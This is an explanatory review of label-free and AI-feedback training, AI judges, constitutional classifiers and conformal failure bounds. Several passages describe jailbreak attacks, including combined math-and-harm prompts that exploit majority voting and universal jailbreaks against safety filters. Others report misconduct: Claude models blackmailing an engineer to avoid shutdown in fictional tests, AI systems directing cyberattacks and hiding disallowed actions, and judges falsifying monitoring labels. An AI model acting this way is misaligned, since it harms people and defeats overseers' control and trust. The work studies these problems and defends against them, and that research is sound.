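As with labels from several annotators, wrong labels do far less harm when their errors are independent than when they are shared. Suppose, as a simplification, that 75 of 100 questions have correct labels, and each pushes the model one unit in the same useful direction. If the other 25 each push one unit in an unrelated direction, they partly cancel, and their total is about √25 = 5 units. If all 25 push in the same direction, their total is 25 units. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the useful push is 7,500 units, compared with about 50 from unrelated errors or 2,500 from shared ones.

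Wilson and colleagues compared real gradients by their cosine, which is 1 for two gradients in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For questions where the majority answer was correct, the gradients from true labels had an average cosine of only 0.022 with one another. That is still enough for their shared direction to dominate in batches of more than about 50 questions. The errors from majority voting had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a completely random reward.

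The researchers then estimated the cosine between the average update from majority votes and the average update from true labels. It was within the margin of error of 1 for all five models they tested.

They also flipped some of the true labels, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Both versions flipped about the same number of labels. The table gives the cosine between each resulting update and the one from the original labels, corrected for sampling noise, so it can slightly exceed 1.

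| Labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips preserve the direction of the expected update. If each reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value is ε + (1 − 2ε)r. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for the question, which removes the constant ε and leaves the original signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of labels flipped, the expected update is 60% as long but points the same way. With the length rule, however, the model learns to write shorter responses, and with 30% of labels wrong, the update points slightly away from the right direction. Two copies of a poor labelling rule harm training in the same way.

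Other factors matter besides how strongly errors align. The researchers also tested a learned reward model. Its errors were at least as aligned as those of the length rule, but its cosine was still 0.98, presumably because its errors were smaller.

A cosine near 1 is weak evidence that the filter has learned about rare dangers. The mixing requests share both a topic and a wrong label, so their errors would add up. But if they make up one in 10,000 requests, about 97% of batches of 256 would contain none. The overall update could therefore match the one from true labels almost perfectly even if the filter learned nothing about the gas.

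### The limits of the batch result

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with majority votes and once with true labels. At the end, the vote-based update was still only 14 degrees away from the update that true labels would have given on the same batch. The training also corrected some mistakes on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard MATH-500 problems that the original model's majority got wrong, 13 had a correct majority afterwards, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

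Even so, true labels ended ahead. Across MATH-500, they raised the accuracy of single responses by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for majority votes. For the vote of 64 responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels but only to 77.2% without them. Most of the benefit of voting on the labels was that single responses caught up with the vote. (TTRL's larger headline gain came from another model and from training on the test questions themselves.)

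A larger batch did not close the gap. One possible cause is that errors build up over time. The total errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would, but the researchers could measure this over only nine steps. They had just two training runs per type of label and did not analyse what happened after step 20. Qwen models are also an unusually easy case, since earlier research found that they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

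### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts can both be right, because He et al. describe where the model's answers to a single question end up if training on it continues, while Wilson et al. describe the direction of each early step across many questions. The two problems that went from wrong to right after training on other problems fit Wilson et al.'s account better.

Collapse occurred with more training problems, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that unrelated errors cancel, since a larger and more varied set should then be safer. Repetition isn't enough to explain it either. The run on 16,384 problems collapsed even though its 600 batches of 32 amounted to little more than one pass through the set. Those batches were smaller than the 50 or so questions that a related model needed for the useful direction to dominate, so incomplete cancellation may have contributed.

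Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism by which errors could start out unrelated and become shared. In this model, there are N yes-or-no questions. Each has a parameter of its own, and all of them also depend on one shared parameter, which could stand for a general preference for "yes". The model answers each question three times and trains on the vote. If it says "yes" with probability p, the average push towards "yes" is

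F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose that half of the questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in the shared parameter, as Wilson and colleagues would expect. If every question then shifts slightly towards "yes" by chance, to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. Because these no longer cancel, the shared parameter moves further towards "yes", which increases the shift.

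A shared bias shrinks when the answers are already confident. If the questions start at 0.9 and 0.1, a similar bias moves them to about 0.92 and 0.12. The pushes are then 0.062 and −0.080, which together reduce the bias. A shared bias grows only while the answers lie between about 0.21 and 0.79.

The result is a race. Training makes each question more confident, which eventually protects it, but with more questions the model returns to each one less often. The shared parameter receives a push at every step whatever the number of questions. A larger set therefore gives the bias more time to grow before the answers settle. Collapse begins at roughly

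N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the first chance tilt, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each question, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving λ makes the safe number of questions about four times as large.

In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near 80% below that number but fell to 50% above it, where the model gave the same answer to everything. The threshold is similar to the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but it depends on the value of λ that Ding chose, so the match isn't evidence for the theory.

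Ding also trained a small network to compare the sums of two sets of three digits. A version built so that no shared preference could arise never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared parameter back. Predictions of collapse based on the untrained network's properties were weaker. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One type of network that should have been almost immune collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

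Rewarding a balance of "yes" and "no" answers did not work either. The network stopped giving the same answer every time but settled on another pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

Ding did not test pretrained language models, so this link between the two accounts is plausible but not yet established. The two accounts still lead to different practical advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions so that errors don't repeat, while the results of He and colleagues favour small sets of questions. Varied questions may improve each training step, while small sets limit how much the steps change the model overall.

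Wrong labels clearly matter in longer runs. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated majority-vote training but left out every question whose majority answer was wrong, and training stayed stable. With the wrong labels included, the votes became less accurate before the model's performance dropped sharply.

### Harmful requests in the training data

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied what TTRL does when some of the requests a model receives are harmful, as can happen in deployment. They trained five chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on AMC mathematics problems mixed with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. There were six jailbreaks for every ten mathematics problems.

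They used three collections of jailbreaks and measured the attack success rate, the percentage of held-out jailbreaks whose responses another model classified as harmful. Training on mathematics alone changed this rate very little in most cases. The table shows the rate before and after mixed training, followed by accuracy on the AMC problems. The last column gives the range across the three mixtures.

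| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | AMC at start | AMC after mathematics only | AMC after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7–13.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3–36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2–6.1 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1–21.7 |
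| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0–9.0 |

Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to amplification, in which training rewards a model for its usual response, whether that is refusing or complying. A model that usually refuses therefore comes to refuse more often.

This explanation does not fully account for the smallest Qwen model, which gave harmful responses to 74% of the prompts in one collection before training and to none afterwards. Khattar and colleagues suggest that this gain in safety was partly an accident of how TTRL counts votes, which favours refusals. If a response contains no number, the program uses its last word or word fragment as the answer. Refusals tend to end alike, whereas harmful responses end in many different ways. If 16 of 64 responses refuse with the same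 last word and the other 48 comply with 48 different endings, the refusal wins the vote.

In every case, training on the mixture also produced lower accuracy in mathematics than training on mathematics alone, and the two smaller Llama models became less accurate than they were before training. Their responses became formulaic, and the smallest model often answered 0 whatever the problem. A stock phrase and a sensible refusal both count as failed attacks, so a low attack success rate may overstate how much safer such a model has become.

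Mixing in 50 ordinary instructions instead of the jailbreaks had the opposite effect on safety. Attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, including from 9% to 22% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 4% to 20% for the 3-billion one. The researchers suspect that rewarding the models for following ordinary instructions made them more compliant in general. This is worrying for the chatbot company, because most of its requests are ordinary instructions.

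An attacker could also exploit the vote. Khattar and colleagues found that prompts combining a harmful request with a mathematics problem could make models more harmful, because agreement on the mathematics earned a reward for the whole response. Ignoring votes without a numerical answer worked against jailbreak prompts separate from the mathematics problems in the case they show, but not against the combined prompts.

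### Checking the vote with a proof

These failures all arise because agreement alone earns a reward. One remedy is to reward the majority answer only if something outside the model confirms it. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a computer can run a program against tests, or check in seconds a formal proof that took a mathematician months to find.

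*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority answer from eight responses to a mathematics problem, translates the problem and the answer into the formal language Lean, and tries to prove the answer correct. If Lean accepts the proof, the responses with that answer get a reward. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the computation needed.

A failed proof doesn't mean the answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. After a failed proof, the system slightly penalises the majority answer and sets the rewards for the others by how common they are. Suppose four responses give the majority answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. Each response with the second answer gets about 0.09, the one with the third gets −0.25, and the majority responses get just below zero. This keeps training going, but it rewards the second answer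 without any evidence that it is right.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general tasks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL therefore roughly matched training on true labels. Giving no reward after a failed proof did 1.3 points worse on average. Rewarding the majority even after a failed proof scored 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2, worse than plain voting. By Chen and colleagues' formula, this variant gives the same rewards as plain voting, so the gap may reflect differences between runs or in the implementation rather than false consensus, as they claim.

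Lean almost never accepts a false proof, but the translation into Lean can state the wrong problem. Of the answers the whole system accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% of those a language model judge accepted. However, the Lean system accepted only 88.0% of correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. The Lean system still makes shared errors if the translation repeatedly misstates one type of problem.

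He and colleagues tried a check that requires fewer resources, in which the model judges its own solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Self-checking clearly beat an entropy reward. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit the checker, and then recovered. The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while its instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

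### A second model as verifier

Proofs and arithmetic can't settle whether an essay is good or a request is dangerous. For such open-ended tasks, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, measure the probability that a separate language model assigns to each word of a response. They reward responses whose words are probable, rather than asking the model for a verdict. In one of their examples, a thoughtful answer had an average surprise of 0.6 and an empty one 3.4, which correspond to typical word probabilities of about 55% and 3%.

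Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a larger model as the verifier. Two AI judges compared responses from before and after training. The trained versions won 52.5% to 71.4% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Gorbett and Shirazi write that one trained model matched a model trained on preference data, but it won only 44% of the direct comparisons between the two.

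Part of the gain did not depend on the verifier's knowledge. One small Qwen model reached a win rate of 55.8% even with a verifier whose parameters were random. With trained verifiers, its win rate was 59.2% to 70.0%, and larger verifiers generally led to higher rates. The model reached 63.0% as its own verifier and 70.0% with the best verifier from another family, which suggests that a verifier's independence from the model helps, as well as its size.

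A second model can't correct a misconception that both models share, and language models' errors are often correlated. The reward also measures how expected a response is, a weaker standard than a proof. Gorbett and Shirazi did not use human judges or test long training runs, so it is unknown whether this reward would also eventually lead to a collapse.

### Buying labels for selected questions

When people can supply correct answers, developers can pay for a few and use the model's majority vote for the rest. Wang and colleagues found that randomly choosing which questions people answer works poorly, because wrong votes on the remaining questions still cause a collapse.

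They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages of a question's responses. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer. If the other three are right, the true label reverses every advantage, and the gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.7. If none of the eight is right, the true label only sets every advantage to zero, and the gap is 2.8. A label is therefore most valuable when the model often finds the right answer but gives the same wrong answer more often.

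Calculating this gap requires the label, so the method, CARE, uses two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's internal state, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable, buys labels for the doubtful questions with the largest estimated gap, and drops the rest. The classifiers keep learning from these labels.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Both methods in the middle rows bought labels for 20% of the questions.

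| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only (TTRL) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes plus random true labels | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for everything | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and full labelling. With the smallest model, it matched full labelling using 40% of the labels. Dropping questions was important, since a version that used the true gaps to choose which questions to label, but kept all the remaining votes, did worse than CARE on all three models. Wang and colleagues judge a method by its best checkpoint during training, and finding that checkpoint takes additional labelled problems.

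Of the three remedies, a proof checker would not help the chatbot company, because it cannot determine whether a request is dangerous. A second model might recognise the garden products if its training text covered them, but the developers would have to ask it about the danger, because a measure of how expected a response is could favour a friendly answer. Bought labels would help only if CARE chose a mixing request for labelling. As with pseudo-labelling, the vote looks reliable when a request is voted "harmless" every time, so CARE would keep the vote and spend its budget on labels for other requests.

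## AI judgments from written principles in place of human harm labels

Developers can give a model written rules and ask it whether an answer is harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used this approach in *Constitutional AI* to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They relied instead on 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

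Constitutional AI, a method from Bai and colleagues, changes one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a chatbot against a reward model based on people's choices between pairs of answers. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes the choices about harm instead of people. Bai and colleagues call the reward model a preference model.

### From principles to a trained chatbot

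The process starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which will often help with harmful requests too. In the first stage, this chatbot corrects its own answers:

1. A program gives the chatbot a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The program picks a principle at random and asks the chatbot to criticise its answer on that basis.
3. The chatbot rewrites the answer to remove the problem. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions.
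4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In one example, the chatbot first recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised this as an invasion of privacy and advised against it in its revision. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they revised without a critique.

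The second stage replaces the human comparisons:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt.
2. A separate feedback model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The researchers train a preference model on the feedback model's choices about harm and on people's choices about helpfulness.
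4. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot against this preference model.

The feedback model's label is a probability. If it gives "A" a probability of P(A) and "B" a probability of P(B), the label for answer A is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the first answer's label is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. These graded labels worked much better than marking one answer 1 and the other 0. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues limited the labels in this case to between 0.4 and 0.6 because the chatbot otherwise learned to give more extreme responses.

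### The labels that stayed human

The principles replaced human labels only for harm. People still chose the more helpful answer in 135,296 pairs, or 43% of the comparisons used to train the preference model. They also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 provocative prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The original chatbot had also learned helpfulness from human feedback.

Crowdworkers also judged the models, conversing with two at a time and choosing the better answer to each message. In more than 18,000 comparisons across 24 versions of the models, they found the chatbot trained on AI harm labels significantly more harmless than one trained on human harm labels.

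The test favoured the AI labels in one respect. When Anthropic collected the human harm labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded evasive ones. For the final test, it told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections. The chatbot trained on human labels had thus learned a different standard from the one used in the test, which Bai and colleagues think probably lowered its score. Changing the standard is easier with AI labels, because developers can edit the principles and run the program again instead of paying people to repeat the work.

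Too much training on the AI labels caused other problems. The chatbot could become overly harsh, or answer most provocative prompts with stock reassurance, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model presumably scored such phrases too highly, an error that reinforcement learning then amplified. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

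### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared the two kinds of label more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained small PaLM 2 models in the same way on either human preferences or the preferences of a larger PaLM 2 model. People judged the results from these models and from a baseline model without reinforcement learning.

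| Human judgment | Baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Answer more helpful than the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answer harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The difference between human and AI feedback was statistically significant for harmlessness but not for summaries or helpfulness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

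*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the substitution as using an AI judge's estimate in place of the human probability P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. How much any bias matters depends on what the chatbot learns from the estimate.

In Google's study, the AI judge agreed with the human labeller on which answer was less harmful in only 69% to 72% of pairs, depending on the instructions, when guessing would give 50%. Yet the model trained on the AI judge's labels gave harmless answers more often than the model trained on human labels. One possible reason is that the human labels contained many mistakes. The measure of harmlessness also ignored whether an answer was useful, so a model could score well by refusing more often.

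### Agreement among judges

Recent AI judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked 90 chatbot answers for specific violations listed in a rubric. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

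Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.71, which implies that chance would have produced about 54% agreement. Kappa between pairs of people was within 0.05 of that. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), which used 80 samples of models' reasoning and answers, kappa between AI judges and people was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final answers. By other measures in the same study, the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

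Such small samples are unlikely to reveal mistakes on a rare kind of request, and these mistakes would barely lower kappa even if it were computed on the full log. A judge that got all 100 mixing requests wrong and the other 999,900 right would have a kappa of 0.995.

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges on 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, and 300 about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. No judge rated more than about 7% of the violence and crime questions safe. On the other 300, the judges ranged from rating 13% safe to rating 81% safe.

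The judges also disagreed about chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers in the regulated group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were much more lenient, although all six had the same instructions. The study compared the judges only with one another, so it does not show which came closest to human opinion.

A judge can be consistent without being useful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts changed. In the group that included financial advice, Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09, because nearly all of its verdicts were the same. GPT-4o Mini, which had also written the answers, gave every answer in this group the same safety verdict in every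 language.

### Reasons to use written principles

Even if the AI judge is imperfect, people can read the 16 principles it uses and object to any of them. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and work out what standard they add up to. Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc for research, and recommended that a wider group develop the principles for real products.

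An AI judge can also apply the same written principles to hundreds of thousands of examples without getting tired, though its judgments may still change with the phrasing or language. It can spare people the distressing work of reading harmful answers to label them, or of spending hours trying to provoke them when testing a chatbot by hand.

Developers now use AI judges for more than choosing between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the statistical review, describes how their use spread to evaluation and to rubric-based rewards, in which a model scores answers against written criteria. These rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

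Bai and colleagues warned that developers who no longer need human labellers may release a system that nobody has observed closely, because labellers see what a model does.

### Filters trained on examples written to order

Developers can also use written rules to generate training data for a filter like the chatbot company's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules list both harmful and harmless categories, because a filter trained only on harmful examples tends to block too much. The published example classifies acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining the properties of household chemicals as harmless.

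The researchers turn the rules into a filter as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category.
2. Programs translate, reword and otherwise vary these examples, and a model writes simulated attacks.
3. The researchers add ordinary harmless text from human contractors.
4. They fine-tune one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier works while the chatbot is writing and can stop it partway through.

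Here the program prompts a model to write an example of a given category, and that category determines the label, whereas in ordinary labelling a person labels an existing example. This makes it easy to produce a large training set for a new danger, and nobody has to read harmful text to label it. But a label is right only if the model wrote text that fits the requested category and the category was correctly classed as harmful or harmless.

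### Human attackers and refusal costs

Sharma and colleagues then offered people up to $15,000 to break a prototype by getting it to answer ten questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Nobody submitted one that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

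This result is weak evidence about a usable product, because the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though by more for questions about chemistry. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%, but the paid attackers had not tried to break it. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

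*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported the results of attacks by people on systems with much lower refusal rates. The first system followed the 2025 design. The second replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. The third screened all traffic with a classifier that takes little compute and checked about 10% of it with a more accurate one. The final system also used probes that read the chatbot's internal activations.

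| System | Refusals | Human testing | Attacks that worked on every target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% of traffic | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.1% on a public set of chats | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Request and answer together | 0.1% on the same set | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two stages | 0.1% on the same set* | 569,000 queries | None in the paid programme |
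| Two stages with probes | 0.05% of traffic | Over 1,700 hours | None |

(*This figure is for the second stage used alone.)

The rebuilt 2025 design is the most informative case. Automated tests had suggested such filters were robust at a low refusal rate, but people found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each. Experts outside the paid programme also used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. "None" in the table therefore means a particular group of people did not find a universal jailbreak.

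The standards also changed between tests. For the first three systems, an attack counted if its answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the last two, the reported result is for answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, which are harder to obtain. The later systems may still be better. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt 2025 design, about 19 per million queries, and two in its successor, about 9 per million. But at the older rate, attackers would have found only about four in the successor, so finding two could be luck.

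The reduction in refusals is much clearer. In a million requests, a rate of 44% means 440,000 refusals and a rate of 0.05% means 500. Cunningham and colleagues also cut computation to less than a fortieth of the amount used by the system that reads requests and answers together.

These developers used AI-generated labels in place of human harm labels to train their systems, but they still relied on people to test them. Crowdworkers compared Anthropic's chatbots, human raters judged Google's models, and paid attackers looked for weaknesses in the filters. A language model graded the attackers' results against a rubric. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful attackers of the prototype had mostly exploited this grading instead of defeating the filter.

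The attackers worked from eight or ten questions that the developers already knew to be dangerous. Their attempts show how well the filter resists someone trying to get past it, but are unlikely to reveal a question, such as a mixing request, that someone might ask innocently and whose danger nobody has thought of.

### Training on documents about a model's principles

Anthropic has since tried teaching its models the principles themselves and the reasons for them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in fictional tests of Claude 4 models. In some tests, a model facing shutdown could blackmail an engineer to prevent it, and sometimes did. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests involved an AI agent that could use tools and act on its own.

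Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's preference model was even less effective. The researchers think this is because the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI agent should behave in such situations. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

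The most efficient training set looked quite different from the tests and consisted of users facing ethical dilemmas who asked the assistant for advice. Claude wrote a first answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, much as in the 2022 method. This constitution describes Claude's character and values much more fully than the original 16 principles. The rate of misconduct fell to about 1%, with only a twenty-eighth as much text as training on cases like the tests had needed. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

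Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that discussed the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that explaining principles can help a model behave well in new situations, whereas training directly on a test may improve only the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour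 in others.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* presents less encouraging early results from training a model on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. In realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, documents about well-behaved AI led to scores similar to those from documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Good results in fictional tests therefore don't guarantee good behaviour in real use. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is investigating the causes of such behaviour and wants to use models' internal workings to anticipate how training will affect their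 alignment.

### Missing rules and shared blind spots

All of these methods assume that the principles cover the cases that matter. A reasonable set of rules could miss the mixing requests. If the chatbot company's rules listed questions about household chemicals as harmless, a model asked for harmless examples might write some about the two garden products. The filter would then learn from confident but wrong labels. A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" covers the requests, but it helps only if the judge knows about the gas.

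The judge must also interpret the rules as their authors intended. The six judges' disagreement about financial advice shows how differently "safe" can be interpreted. A judge that takes "harmful" to mean ill-intentioned would miss the polite gardeners' mixing requests. Developers can define the word more precisely once they notice the ambiguity.

Finally, the judge and the model in training must not have the same blind spots. A chatbot that doesn't know about the gas will find nothing wrong with its own answer, however many times it revises. A judge from the same family of models may have the same blind spot, as Anthropic's preference model did when it selected examples of good behaviour.

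Removing bad examples doesn't always solve this problem. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind studied models trained on a teacher model's answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing those answers with a different teacher's removed unwanted behaviour, including blackmail in a fictional test, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining answers apparently still passed on the original teacher's behaviour, and the researchers don't yet know how.

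A judge might also give false labels even when it can identify the right ones. Anthropic has published case studies of advanced models from several developers that include falsified labels in AI monitoring. Rewriting the principles might not prevent this, because the judge can already apply them correctly.

If the company's chemist knows about the gas, written principles have a clear advantage over several of the other substitutes. She can add a rule in which she names the two products and states that mixing them is dangerous. A competent judge could then label all 100 requests correctly. The other rules could outvote hers in a label model that scores rules by agreement, but not here. If she doesn't know about the gas and the judge has no information about it, however, applying the principles more consistently will only repeat the same mistake on all 100 requests.

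## Bounding a failure rate without trusted labels

A company needs to know how often its filter fails before relying on it, however the filter was trained. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the strongest guarantees assume that the test labels are correct. With weak labels, the same calculations still produce a limit, but the true failure rate may be above it.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

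Many filters give each request a danger score and block every request above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing the threshold so that the expected loss stays below a limit α:

1. Collect a calibration set of n examples with true labels that played no part in training.
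2. Choose a loss that never rises as the filter becomes more cautious, such as 1 for each dangerous request that gets through.
3. For each level of caution λ, calculate the average loss R̂(λ) on the calibration set.
4. Use the least cautious level that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one example. Suppose that the calibration set holds 999 dangerous requests, B is 1 and the company wants to miss at most 2% of such requests. The condition becomes (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, so the filter may miss up to 19 of the 999. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the filter misses the next request.

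The proof holds for any filter, even a neural network trained on very poor labels, as long as the calibration examples and the new request are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition. Exchangeability makes the new request equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss can't exceed the limit.

The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the filter becomes more cautious. If the company counted false alarms as well as misses, a more cautious filter could have a higher loss, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the rule can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

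Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over possible calibration sets. The researchers tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

The guarantee is also an average over requests. The 100 mixing requests are 1% of the 10,000 dangerous ones, so a filter could miss all of them, miss 1% of the others, and still meet the 2% limit. To protect a particular group, the company can apply the rule to that group separately and use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. But it must first identify the group and collect true labels for it. With a 2% limit, the rule needs at least 49 examples from the group, and 49 is enough only if the filter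 catches them all.

If the annotators don't know about the gas, they will label the mixing requests harmless. None of them will then enter the calibration set of dangerous requests, so the guarantee won't apply to them.

### When a test finds no failures

A simpler bound applies when experts check n randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the experts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

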